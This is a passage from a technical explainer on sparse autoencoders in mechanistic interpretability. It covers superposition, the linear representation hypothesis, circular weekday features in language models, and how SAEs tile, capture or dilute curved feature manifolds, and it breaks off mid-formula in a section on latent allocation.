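# Sparse autoencoders that represent multidimensional features as single units

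## Sparse autoencoders and features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one into parts. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by finding the quantities it represents and the steps that transform them. An SAE reconstructs each internal state of the larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, sometimes millions, and researchers hope that each direction represents one thing a person can name. Some of what networks represent does not fit this format. For instance, the orientation of a curve in a picture changes along a closed loop, which a single direction cannot represent. Several newer designs therefore represent each such shape as a single unit.

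### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. An image model does much the same for every patch of a picture. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a passage or the presence of a dog's snout. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit firmly to any.

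Single entries of the activation, called neurons, are often poor guides to features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore give a very large number of features their own directions if it can tolerate some overlap among them. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

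Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 shows up as about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This overlap is tolerable if neighbouring features are rarely active together.

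Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate exactly how much sparsity helps in a simple case where two features are stored in one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference. A decoder that takes the positive part as one feature and the negative part as the other makes an error only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. A linear decoder's R² never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are. Reading features out of superposition requires some nonlinearity, which the SAE encoder has.

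Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy networks, but its presence in large trained networks is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one. Neurons that respond to more than one feature are not proof of it. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles in two neurons and then rotates the pair by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions are still at right angles.

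### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind all this stands an assumption about format. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and that the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its value, which is zero when the feature is absent. The value may depend on the input text in a complicated way, because only the step from values to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this format. A network layer is mostly a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

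The formula conflates two claims, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. Olah considered the second claim much deeper. He argued that most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but that the field would have to start over if features do not add. The designs that treat a multidimensional feature as one unit mostly drop the first claim and keep the addition.

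### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, the directions wᵢ are still unknown, and an SAE is a way of estimating them from a large sample of activations. It has n latents, where n is usually much larger than d. Each latent i has an encoder direction uᵢ, a threshold term aᵢ, and a decoder direction vᵢ of length 1. The encoder turns the activation into one coefficient per latent, and the decoder adds the directions back up:

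zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · (x − c) + aᵢ)

x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ + c

The vector c is a learned offset, the dot stands for the inner product, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all the directions and offsets so as to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Without something like this penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same x.

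For example, suppose d = 2 and the autoencoder has three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets and thresholds are zero. The activation x = (2, 0) has inner products 2, −1 and −1 with the three directions. ReLU sets the two negative products to zero, so the code is z = (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2v₁ = (2, 0). The reconstruction is exact even though three latents share two dimensions.

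Suppose two features are active at once, with x = 2v₁ + v₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The code misses the second feature and gives the first a value of 1.5 instead of 2, and the squared error is 0.75. A trained SAE can reduce such errors by choosing encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions. One could also use more computation to search for the best sparse code. Bricken and colleagues decided against this, partly because they worried that a strong solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

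As a side effect, the penalty makes training shrink every active coefficient somewhat below its proper value. With λ = 0.1, the exact code for x = (2, 0) has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Lowering the coefficient to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the problem with a different sparsity rule, TopK. The encoder computes all n inner products, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty on the size of the coefficients, so the shrinkage disappears. The researcher also sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. In the example, k = 1 gives the code (2, 0, 0) for x = (2, 0) at a loss of zero. But TopK does not fix interference. For the activation with two active features,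 even k = 2 changes nothing, because the second-largest inner product is 0.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than the ReLU version at the same number of active latents, and that the gap widens as the SAE grows. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Training at this scale is harder because latents can die, meaning they stop activating altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died in their runs. Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and training dead latents to fit the remaining error reduced the share to 7 percent in the largest SAE.

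A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could reconstruct any activation perfectly by having a latent direction for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. A large SAE can easily do something similar on a smaller scale with a curved feature, by covering the curve with many latents.

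### Features that need several coordinates

A network might represent a feature whose value is an angle t by the point (cos t, sin t) in some plane of its activation space. As t runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the point travels once around a circle. One number specifies a position on the circle, so the circle has intrinsic dimension 1. The smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is the plane, so the circle has span dimension 2. Reading the activation along a single direction therefore loses information. For example, the first axis gives only cos t, which is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees.

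The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 and span dimension 3. The gap can be larger. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) needs only one number to locate a point but spans four dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, stress that a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a low span dimension. This matters in practice because a method that reserves two directions for a feature can represent the circle but not this curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B represents colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as the other coordinate. This surface has intrinsic dimension 2 and span dimension 3.

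The literature calls a curved set of this sort a manifold. Mathematicians define the word more strictly, and Bhalla and colleagues concede that its use for neural networks is partly convention and "partly hope". The manifold is different from the flat subspace around it. The plane contains the circle, but it also contains the centre (0, 0) and every other point off the circle, none of which corresponds to an angle. For example, averaging the points for 0 and 180 degrees gives the centre, which is not a value of the feature. Someone who has found the plane has narrowed the search but still has to find the circle within it.

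Not every set of points in a plane deserves to count as one two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude together take two coordinates, but they could simply be two features that happen to occur together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who reported a circle of weekdays inside language models, proposed a test. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

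- The two parts are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues offer latitude and longitude as a possible case.
- The two parts are never active together. A code for dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed would be one example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are not active together. Only irreducible features are truly multidimensional. A circular feature is irreducible if its angles are spread evenly. Its coordinates, cos t and sin t, are uncorrelated but far from independent, because cos t determines sin t up to its sign. Both are also nonzero at almost every angle. Rotating the axes changes neither property, because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

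The test examines only how the points are distributed, so it doesn't show what the network does with them. Shi and colleagues consider the interpretation of such circles contested, because several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer can also form a circle. Olah proposed continuity as further evidence. If a value that lies between two others in meaning also lies between them in activation space, a single continuous feature becomes the more natural description. He acknowledged that one could probably still describe it as a collection of one-dimensional features. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which description is more useful, and an experiment may not settle that.

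### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear hypothesis to curved features with a model that they call the additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose that the network has M manifolds, 𝓜₁ to 𝓜_M, one for each feature. On any given input only a small set S of them is active, and each active manifold contributes one of its points:

x = sum of mᵢ over all i in S, with each mᵢ a point on 𝓜ᵢ

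S contains far fewer than M manifolds, so the sparsity is the same as before but applies to whole features. Each manifold lies in its own flat subspace. Intrinsic coordinates, such as the angle t, determine a point's position in that subspace, such as (cos t, sin t), and a fixed set of perpendicular directions then maps that position into the full activation space. Superposition now occurs when the span dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than d. For example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 circles in separate planes at right angles to one another, so 2,049 circles require superposition.

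The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction wᵢ. Each point on the ray is fᵢwᵢ with fᵢ ≥ 0, so the sum above becomes f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … with only a few nonzero terms, the formula an ordinary SAE tries to invert. (Strictly, the definition covers only manifolds of limited extent, so each ray must end.) Engels and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar sum of irreducible low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The mixture of manifolds adds an explicit description of the shape each feature traces inside its subspace.

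How well the model fits real networks is unknown. Bhalla and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it holds for neural networks. They chose it as a setting in which they could be rigorous and then see what carries over. Fel and colleagues, who build on it, also call it a hypothesised model. Both the addition and the sparsity are assumptions here, as they were in the linear case.

The model does define the task clearly. In a network with four dimensions, for example, a circle might occupy the first two coordinates, one ray the third, and another ray the fourth. The activation (0.5, 0.87, 2, 0) then decomposes into a point on the circle at 60 degrees and a point on the first ray at distance 2, with the second ray absent. A featurizer, meaning any method that decomposes activations into interpretable units, has to determine which features are present and then where on each of them the activation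 lies. Fel and colleagues argue that these two steps call for different treatment. When selecting features, it makes sense to require that only a few be present. But the position on a feature can be anything, and nothing in the model justifies penalizing the coordinates that express it.

For a feature that lies along a ray, a single coefficient is above zero when the feature is present, and its size gives the position. No single coefficient does both for a circle, so an ordinary SAE must spread the circle over several latents, often by tiling, with each latent active on its own stretch of the curve. Which latents are active then depends on the feature's position as well as its presence. Block-sparse designs, which switch groups of directions on and off together, are one way to separate presence from position again.

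## Days of the week: a circle found among ordinary latents

The best-known circle of this kind represents the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found it with ordinary SAEs by sorting the latents into groups after training and rebuilding the feature from a single group. Earlier work had already found that small networks trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, place numbers on circles. But Engels and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that a language model computes with a circular representation of a concept.

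### Two scores for irreducibility

A feature is reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into two parts, y₁ and y₂, that are either independent or never active together. Engels and colleagues call the feature separable if the parts are independent, so that p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁)p(y₂), and a mixture if they are never active together, so that y₂ is constant over one of two separate sets of points. A normally distributed cloud of points is always separable, however many dimensions it fills, because the coordinates along its principal axes are independent.

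Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores:

separability index = the smallest mutual information between y₁ and y₂ over all rotations

mixture index = the largest share of points with |v · f + c| < ε × rms(v · f + c), over all v and c

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one part from knowing the other. A value near zero means some rotation makes the parts almost independent. In the second formula, f is a point of the feature, v is a direction, c is a shift and rms is the root mean square over all points. The formula describes a narrow band across the cloud, placed to contain as many points as possible, and ε (here 0.1) sets its width. If one band contains most of the points, they probably belong to a feature with fewer dimensions. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability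 index and a low mixture index.

### Rebuilding a feature from its latents

The search relies on the fact that SAEs tend to tile a circle with many latents. If an SAE used only two, both would have to be active at almost every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a larger SAE is likely to use more. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions. With ten evenly spaced latents, for example, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.81. Latents on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine similarity of −1, but a chain of similar neighbours still connects them.

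The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of one layer.
2. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
3. Run activations through the SAE, but decode them with the latents of one group only. Skip any activation for which the whole group is inactive.
4. Project the reconstructions onto a few planes and look for irreducible shapes, either by eye or with the two scores. The planes come from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most.

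Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial ten-dimensional data in which every point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents. Almost every latent that stayed alive lay in one plane or the other, the clustering separated the two sets, and the reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case because the two circles were never active together and so could not interfere.

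The researchers then grouped SAE latents from two language models. For GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they took an existing SAE with about 25,000 latents on layer 7 and divided the latents into 1,000 groups with spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting up a network of similarities. For Mistral 7B, a larger model, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 latents each. That was too many for spectral clustering, so on layer 8 they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each set of latents that remained connected as a group. This gave roughly 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 latents.

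### Weekdays, months and years

The researchers inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 groups by eye. Three stood out, representing the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity, and the circle's radius grew with it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

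Mistral 7B also had circles for days of the week and months, with a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday and a "winter" region between December and January. Among roughly 2,000 Mistral groups, the researchers found no other clearly irreducible feature.

The scores only partly match the visual search, so they can narrow it down, but a person still has to recognise the feature. Engels and colleagues measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 for the weekday group. That mixture index is lower than a typical group's, but a perfect, evenly filled circle would score only about 0.22. The weekday score is higher because the tokens cluster at seven places around the circle. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another way of combining the scores, months fell to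 105th.

Engels and colleagues did not know why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring groups, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss some, or there may be few to find. One of their theoretical results would fit the last possibility. They proved that a layer has room for exponentially many multidimensional features in almost perpendicular subspaces, but that doubling the dimension of the features cuts the exponent in the guaranteed number to a quarter of its value. If the true capacity is close to this lower bound, training would strongly favor giving each feature as few dimensions as possible. But the upper bound they proved is far higher, so the strength of this effect is unclear.

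### Moving a day around the circle

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". The 49 weekday problems used durations of one to seven days, and the 144 month problems used durations of one to twelve months. Mistral 7B solved 31 weekday problems and 125 month problems, and Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but solved only 8 and 10, about what random guessing would achieve, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic with it. Mistral got every seven-day problem wrong, even though the answer is the starting day.

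The intervention changes the starting day by editing the activation at the day's token in one layer, leaving the text unchanged. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a plane, with the seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle. They then moved the point from, say, Monday's position to Thursday's. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the problems, in case that part of the activation also encoded the day. If the model computes its answer from the circle, "two days from Monday" should now give Saturday instead of Wednesday.

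The researchers ran 294 such replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both models, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components, but this comparison is uneven because the five-component replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the old day. All the effects faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

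These experiments used planes fitted with the help of labels, not the plane from the SAE. A further test on Mistral compared the two kinds of plane. It measured the logit (the model's score for a possible next token) of the original answer minus that of the new answer, so a negative value means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8, the plane fitted directly to the activations gave an average of −2.58, and the plane from the SAE group gave −2.01. The SAE plane did slightly worse at this layer but carried over better to other layers. When the researchers applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the directly fitted one had no useful effect (0.029), while the SAE plane gave −2.32. Engels and colleagues took this as a hint that the SAE had found the more robust feature, and a result from one task in one model can't support much more than that.

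They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, where no real weekday lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so both coordinates matter, since neither determines the angle alone. But seven ordinary linear readouts, one for each possible answer, could produce the same pattern, so this result does not show that the model handles the two coordinates as a single object.

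Two other findings make the single-feature description more natural. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shifted the point towards Monday, and phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" shifted it towards Wednesday, which is the kind of continuity that Olah proposed as evidence. The answer may also have its own circle. At the final token, a clear circle of answers appeared in layer 25, but only after the researchers subtracted everything that the starting day or the duration could explain separately. Mistral may therefore add days by combining angles, as small networks do in modular addition, though the experiments do not establish the algorithm.

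Later work supports the claim that models use the weekday representation. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B in small steps from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

Engels and colleagues also considered defining irreducibility through interventions, so that a subspace would count as a representation if replacing its contents always changed the output accordingly. They decided against this because it requires a chosen set of prompts, so it cannot guide a search for features nobody has thought of yet.

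### Grouping latents by direction

The weakest part of the procedure is the grouping, which depends on a similarity threshold. In Mistral, a low threshold merged all the latents into one group and a high one left each latent on its own, but the weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

Gao and colleagues also looked for structure in the directions of latents, in an appendix to their 2024 paper on large SAEs. They started from a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that features may lie in separate subspaces. If so, some rotation of the activation space and some ordering of the latents should arrange the encoder directions in blocks, with each latent using only the dimensions of its own subspace. To look for these blocks, they computed a singular value decomposition of the encoder directions, which gives perpendicular axes, and then placed latents with similar profiles along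 these axes next to one another.

Gao and colleagues found two "fuzzily separated" subspaces. About 25 percent of the latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and the others lay mostly in the rest. Each latent in the smaller subspace responded to effectively fewer than 100 different tokens, while some in the larger one responded to as many as 1,000. The latents in the smaller subspace also tended to have longer encoder directions, which Gao and colleagues thought might have helped the decomposition separate the two groups. A subspace that contains a quarter of all latents is much too large to be a single feature. The result describes the broad layout of the activation space and provides no way to pick out a circle.

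Latents that belong together need not have related directions, although both attempts assumed that they do. Four latents that point along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point in a plane, with no more than two active at a time. The cosine similarity of any two of them is 0 or −1, so a method that links similar directions would not group any of them. Engels and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.5, which links two latents only if they are at most 60 degrees apart, so a chain around a circle requires at least six evenly spaced latents.

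Bhalla and colleagues found the same problem in a trained SAE. They took three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and used labelled data to select the top three latents for each. They then compared five measures of similarity to see which sorted the nine latents into the right groups. The cosine similarity of decoder directions failed, even though weekdays were one of the cases. Two measures of which latents are active together did best: the probability that one latent is active given that another is, and the couplings in an Ising model, a statistical model of interacting on-off units. The test covered only nine latents, and it does not rule out that a chain of intermediate latents connects those that point in different directions. But it shows that direction alone is an unreliable guide, and Engels and colleagues had themselves suggested combining it with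 a measure of joint activity.

Even better grouping rules can only group the latents the SAE has learned. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the latents for one feature together, and a latent that responds to several features makes the boundaries between groups unclear. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". Block-sparse designs instead group the directions during training.

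## What an ordinary sparse autoencoder does with a curved feature

An ordinary SAE can represent a circle without error, for instance with four latents whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the encoder uses the same directions and all offsets and thresholds are zero, the point at 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.5), has the code (0.87, 0.5, 0, 0), and the point at 150 degrees, (−0.87, 0.5), has the code (0, 0.5, 0.87, 0).

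This code preserves the circle's geometry but doesn't mark the four latents as one feature. In a trained SAE, they would be four latents among tens of thousands. If the circle represented the days of the week, someone who looked only at the first latent would see it active for about half the week and would have no particular reason to look for the other three.

### Why tiling pays

The four-latent solution uses two active latents at most angles, and training rewards using fewer. Take a TopK SAE with k = 1. The best it can do is project each point onto the nearest latent's direction. If that direction is an angle δ away, the coefficient is cos δ and the part left over has length sin δ. With n evenly spaced latents, the worst points lie halfway between two neighbours, where δ is π/n in radians:

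worst residual = sin(π/n)

Four latents leave a worst residual of 0.71. Bringing it below 0.1 takes 32 latents, because 31 still leave 0.101.

Real SAEs allow dozens of active latents per token, but all the features present on the token share them. If one latent points almost exactly at the current position on the circle, it can represent that position in place of two latents, which leaves one more available for some other feature.

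An L1 penalty favours tiling too. At 45 degrees the four-latent code is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Its coefficients add up to 1.41, whereas a single latent pointing straight at the point would need a coefficient of 1. If the encoder always finds the exact code that uses the two nearest latents, the average sum of coefficients around the circle with n latents is tan(π/n) divided by π/n. The table shows how both incentives change with the number of latents.

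| Evenly spaced latents | Worst residual, one active | R², one active | Average sum of coefficients, exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.987 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.098 | 0.997 | 1.003 |

The early latents reduce the loss most, but each extra latent still reduces it a little. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out the limiting case for an idealised L1 dictionary that always finds the best code. As the dictionary gets wider, it splits the data more finely until every ray from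 the origin that contains data has its own latent.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues use the term "subspace capture" for the compact alternative to tiling. An SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if one fixed group of at most s latents, where s is the dimension of the manifold's span, reconstructs every point of the manifold to within ε on its own.

They proved that capture follows from three conditions:

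- The SAE has s latents whose directions span exactly the flat subspace that contains the manifold.
- No two latents in the whole SAE are too similar. The cosine similarity of any pair, ignoring its sign, must be below 1/(2s − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere.
- The SAE reconstructs every point of the manifold with an error of at most ε.

The s latents then reconstruct the manifold on their own with an error of order ε. This result depends mostly on the second condition. When all directions are this dissimilar, a code that reconstructs a point well must put nearly all its weight on the right group, because no combination of a few other latents can approximate that point.

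The theorem describes what a good set of directions would achieve but does not show that training finds one. It also assumes a better encoder than an SAE has, orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a code by adding one well-fitting direction at a time. The theorem allows negative coefficients, whereas an ordinary SAE has only non-negative ones. Two latents in an SAE can therefore reach only the angles between their directions, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. The four latents along the axes reconstruct the circle perfectly but fail the theorem's conditions, since opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1. A tiled circle also fails them, since neighbouring latents point in similar directions (with 32 evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98).

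Without capture, an SAE tiles the manifold in one of two ways. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, and the sets of latents active at different places hardly overlap, as with the 32 latents at k = 1. The number of latents depends on the manifold's size and how finely the SAE covers it, rather than on the span dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. Many latents overlap in what they represent, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability, because the geometry survives without any coherent organisation.

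They used artificial activations with 128 dimensions to test when each pattern occurs. The data contained 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. Each manifold had its own randomly placed subspace, and the researchers scaled them all to the same average size so that large ones would not dominate the training. Every activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

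The capture score compared each manifold's true contribution with the output of the few latents whose directions best fitted that manifold, with all other latents switched off. An R² near 1 with only s latents counted as capture. The SAEs shattered the manifolds at low k, came closest to capture at intermediate k, and shifted to dilution at high k. The latents formed the clearest groups at k of about 8 to 16.

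That range makes sense because the span dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, so four of them together span 10.5 dimensions on average. An SAE with k well below that has too few active latents to give each active manifold a full set of coordinates, and one with k well above it has more than it needs. In real networks, nobody knows how many manifolds are active on a token or how many dimensions they span, and both numbers presumably vary from token to token, so a single k can't be right for all of them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found the same local coverage in a separate synthetic test that kept four latents active per input.

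### Latents on the manifolds of a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B, using labelled data for manifolds such as colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. They trained five kinds of SAE on 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 19: ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each activation. JumpReLU sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets also reconstruct the activation on their own. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the analysis included only the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

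None of this produced compact capture. When the researchers added latents one at a time, in order of how much they helped, the explained variance of a manifold levelled off only well after the number of latents had passed the manifold's span dimension, which is the pattern of dilution. This result averages over manifolds and SAE types, so it doesn't show whether some types come closer to capture than others.

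The coefficients of individual latents also show the tiling. Plotted against the year, the coefficients of the ten most relevant latents rise and fall smoothly, each over its own range of years, with plenty of overlap. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves and find similar ones for place cells in animals' brains, each of which is active in one part of the animal's surroundings. In most of the SAEs, though, some of the latents for years follow the last digit and become active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. Someone who looked only at examples that activate a last-digit latent could easily miss that it is part of a representation of time.

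Temperature is an easier example. It comes from *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a blog post by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bhalla and colleagues did the work. One latent at the cold end of the temperature manifold is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and one at the hot end has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests that the model has a continuous scale of temperatures.

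The boundaries between latents' regions depend on the type of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle and recorded which latent was most active at each. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, into wedges that meet at the centre, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it along linear boundaries. Both types picked out individual weekdays. The exact shape of a latent's region therefore depends partly on the sparsity rule, not on the language model alone.

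### Grouping latents by joint activity

If a manifold is spread over many latents, the obvious remedy is to find out which latents represent it. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents are active together, because the cosine similarity of their directions is an unreliable guide.

The four latents along the axes show why this can work. If the circle is present on 1 percent of tokens, with all angles equally likely, each latent is active on 0.5 percent of tokens. Two latents at right angles are active together on 0.25 percent, 100 times as often as they would be if they were independent. Opposite latents are never active together, but both have strong links to the latents between them.

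Raw counts of joint activity have two weaknesses. A latent that is active on almost every token coincides with everything, and two latents may coincide only because each of them goes with a third. The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, separates these effects. It records only whether each latent is active, sᵢ = 1, or inactive, sᵢ = −1, and gives each pattern s of active and inactive latents a probability:

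p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j, controlling for all the others, and is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest. The two latents tend to be active together if the coupling is positive and to exclude each other if it is negative.

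The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. In capture, all the latents are active together, so the couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, one latent turns off as another turns on along the manifold, so the couplings are mostly negative. In dilution, there are both positive and negative couplings. Because latents that represent the same manifold can have couplings of either sign, the method groups latents by coupling strength and ignores the sign.

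The full procedure has four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on a large sample of activations.
2. Fit the couplings by adjusting them until each latent's state is as predictable as possible from the states of the others, with a penalty that discourages weak couplings.
3. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings inside each one, using a standard algorithm for networks.
4. Keep a community only if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its coefficients, as one would expect from a manifold with few dimensions.

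On the synthetic data, the groups the procedure found reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold, even for SAEs outside the capture regime, although the groups were less distinct at very low and very high k. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and k = 64, the procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities without labels. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

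The new manifold is the most encouraging result, since a method that only confirms known shapes would be of limited use. But the evidence is a few examples from one SAE, with no count of how many communities were meaningless or how many manifolds the procedure missed. The communities are also least distinct under dilution, the regime that Bhalla and colleagues found in practice. The computation isn't small either, because 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs.

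### Whether manifolds use up the latents

Tiling makes features hard to read, and it might also prevent an SAE from finding other features. If adding another latent to a common manifold always reduces the error a little, rare features may never get one. Michaud and colleagues studied this by adapting a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). To explain why neural networks improve so predictably with size, Brill supposed that a network divides its capacity among many clusters of data, with each unit of capacity going to the cluster where it reduces the error most. Michaud and colleagues replaced capacity with latents and clusters with features.

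In their model, feature i is present on a share pᵢ of activations and receives nᵢ of the SAE's N latents. Its own loss L depends only on that number, so training amounts to choosing the numbers that minimise

total loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

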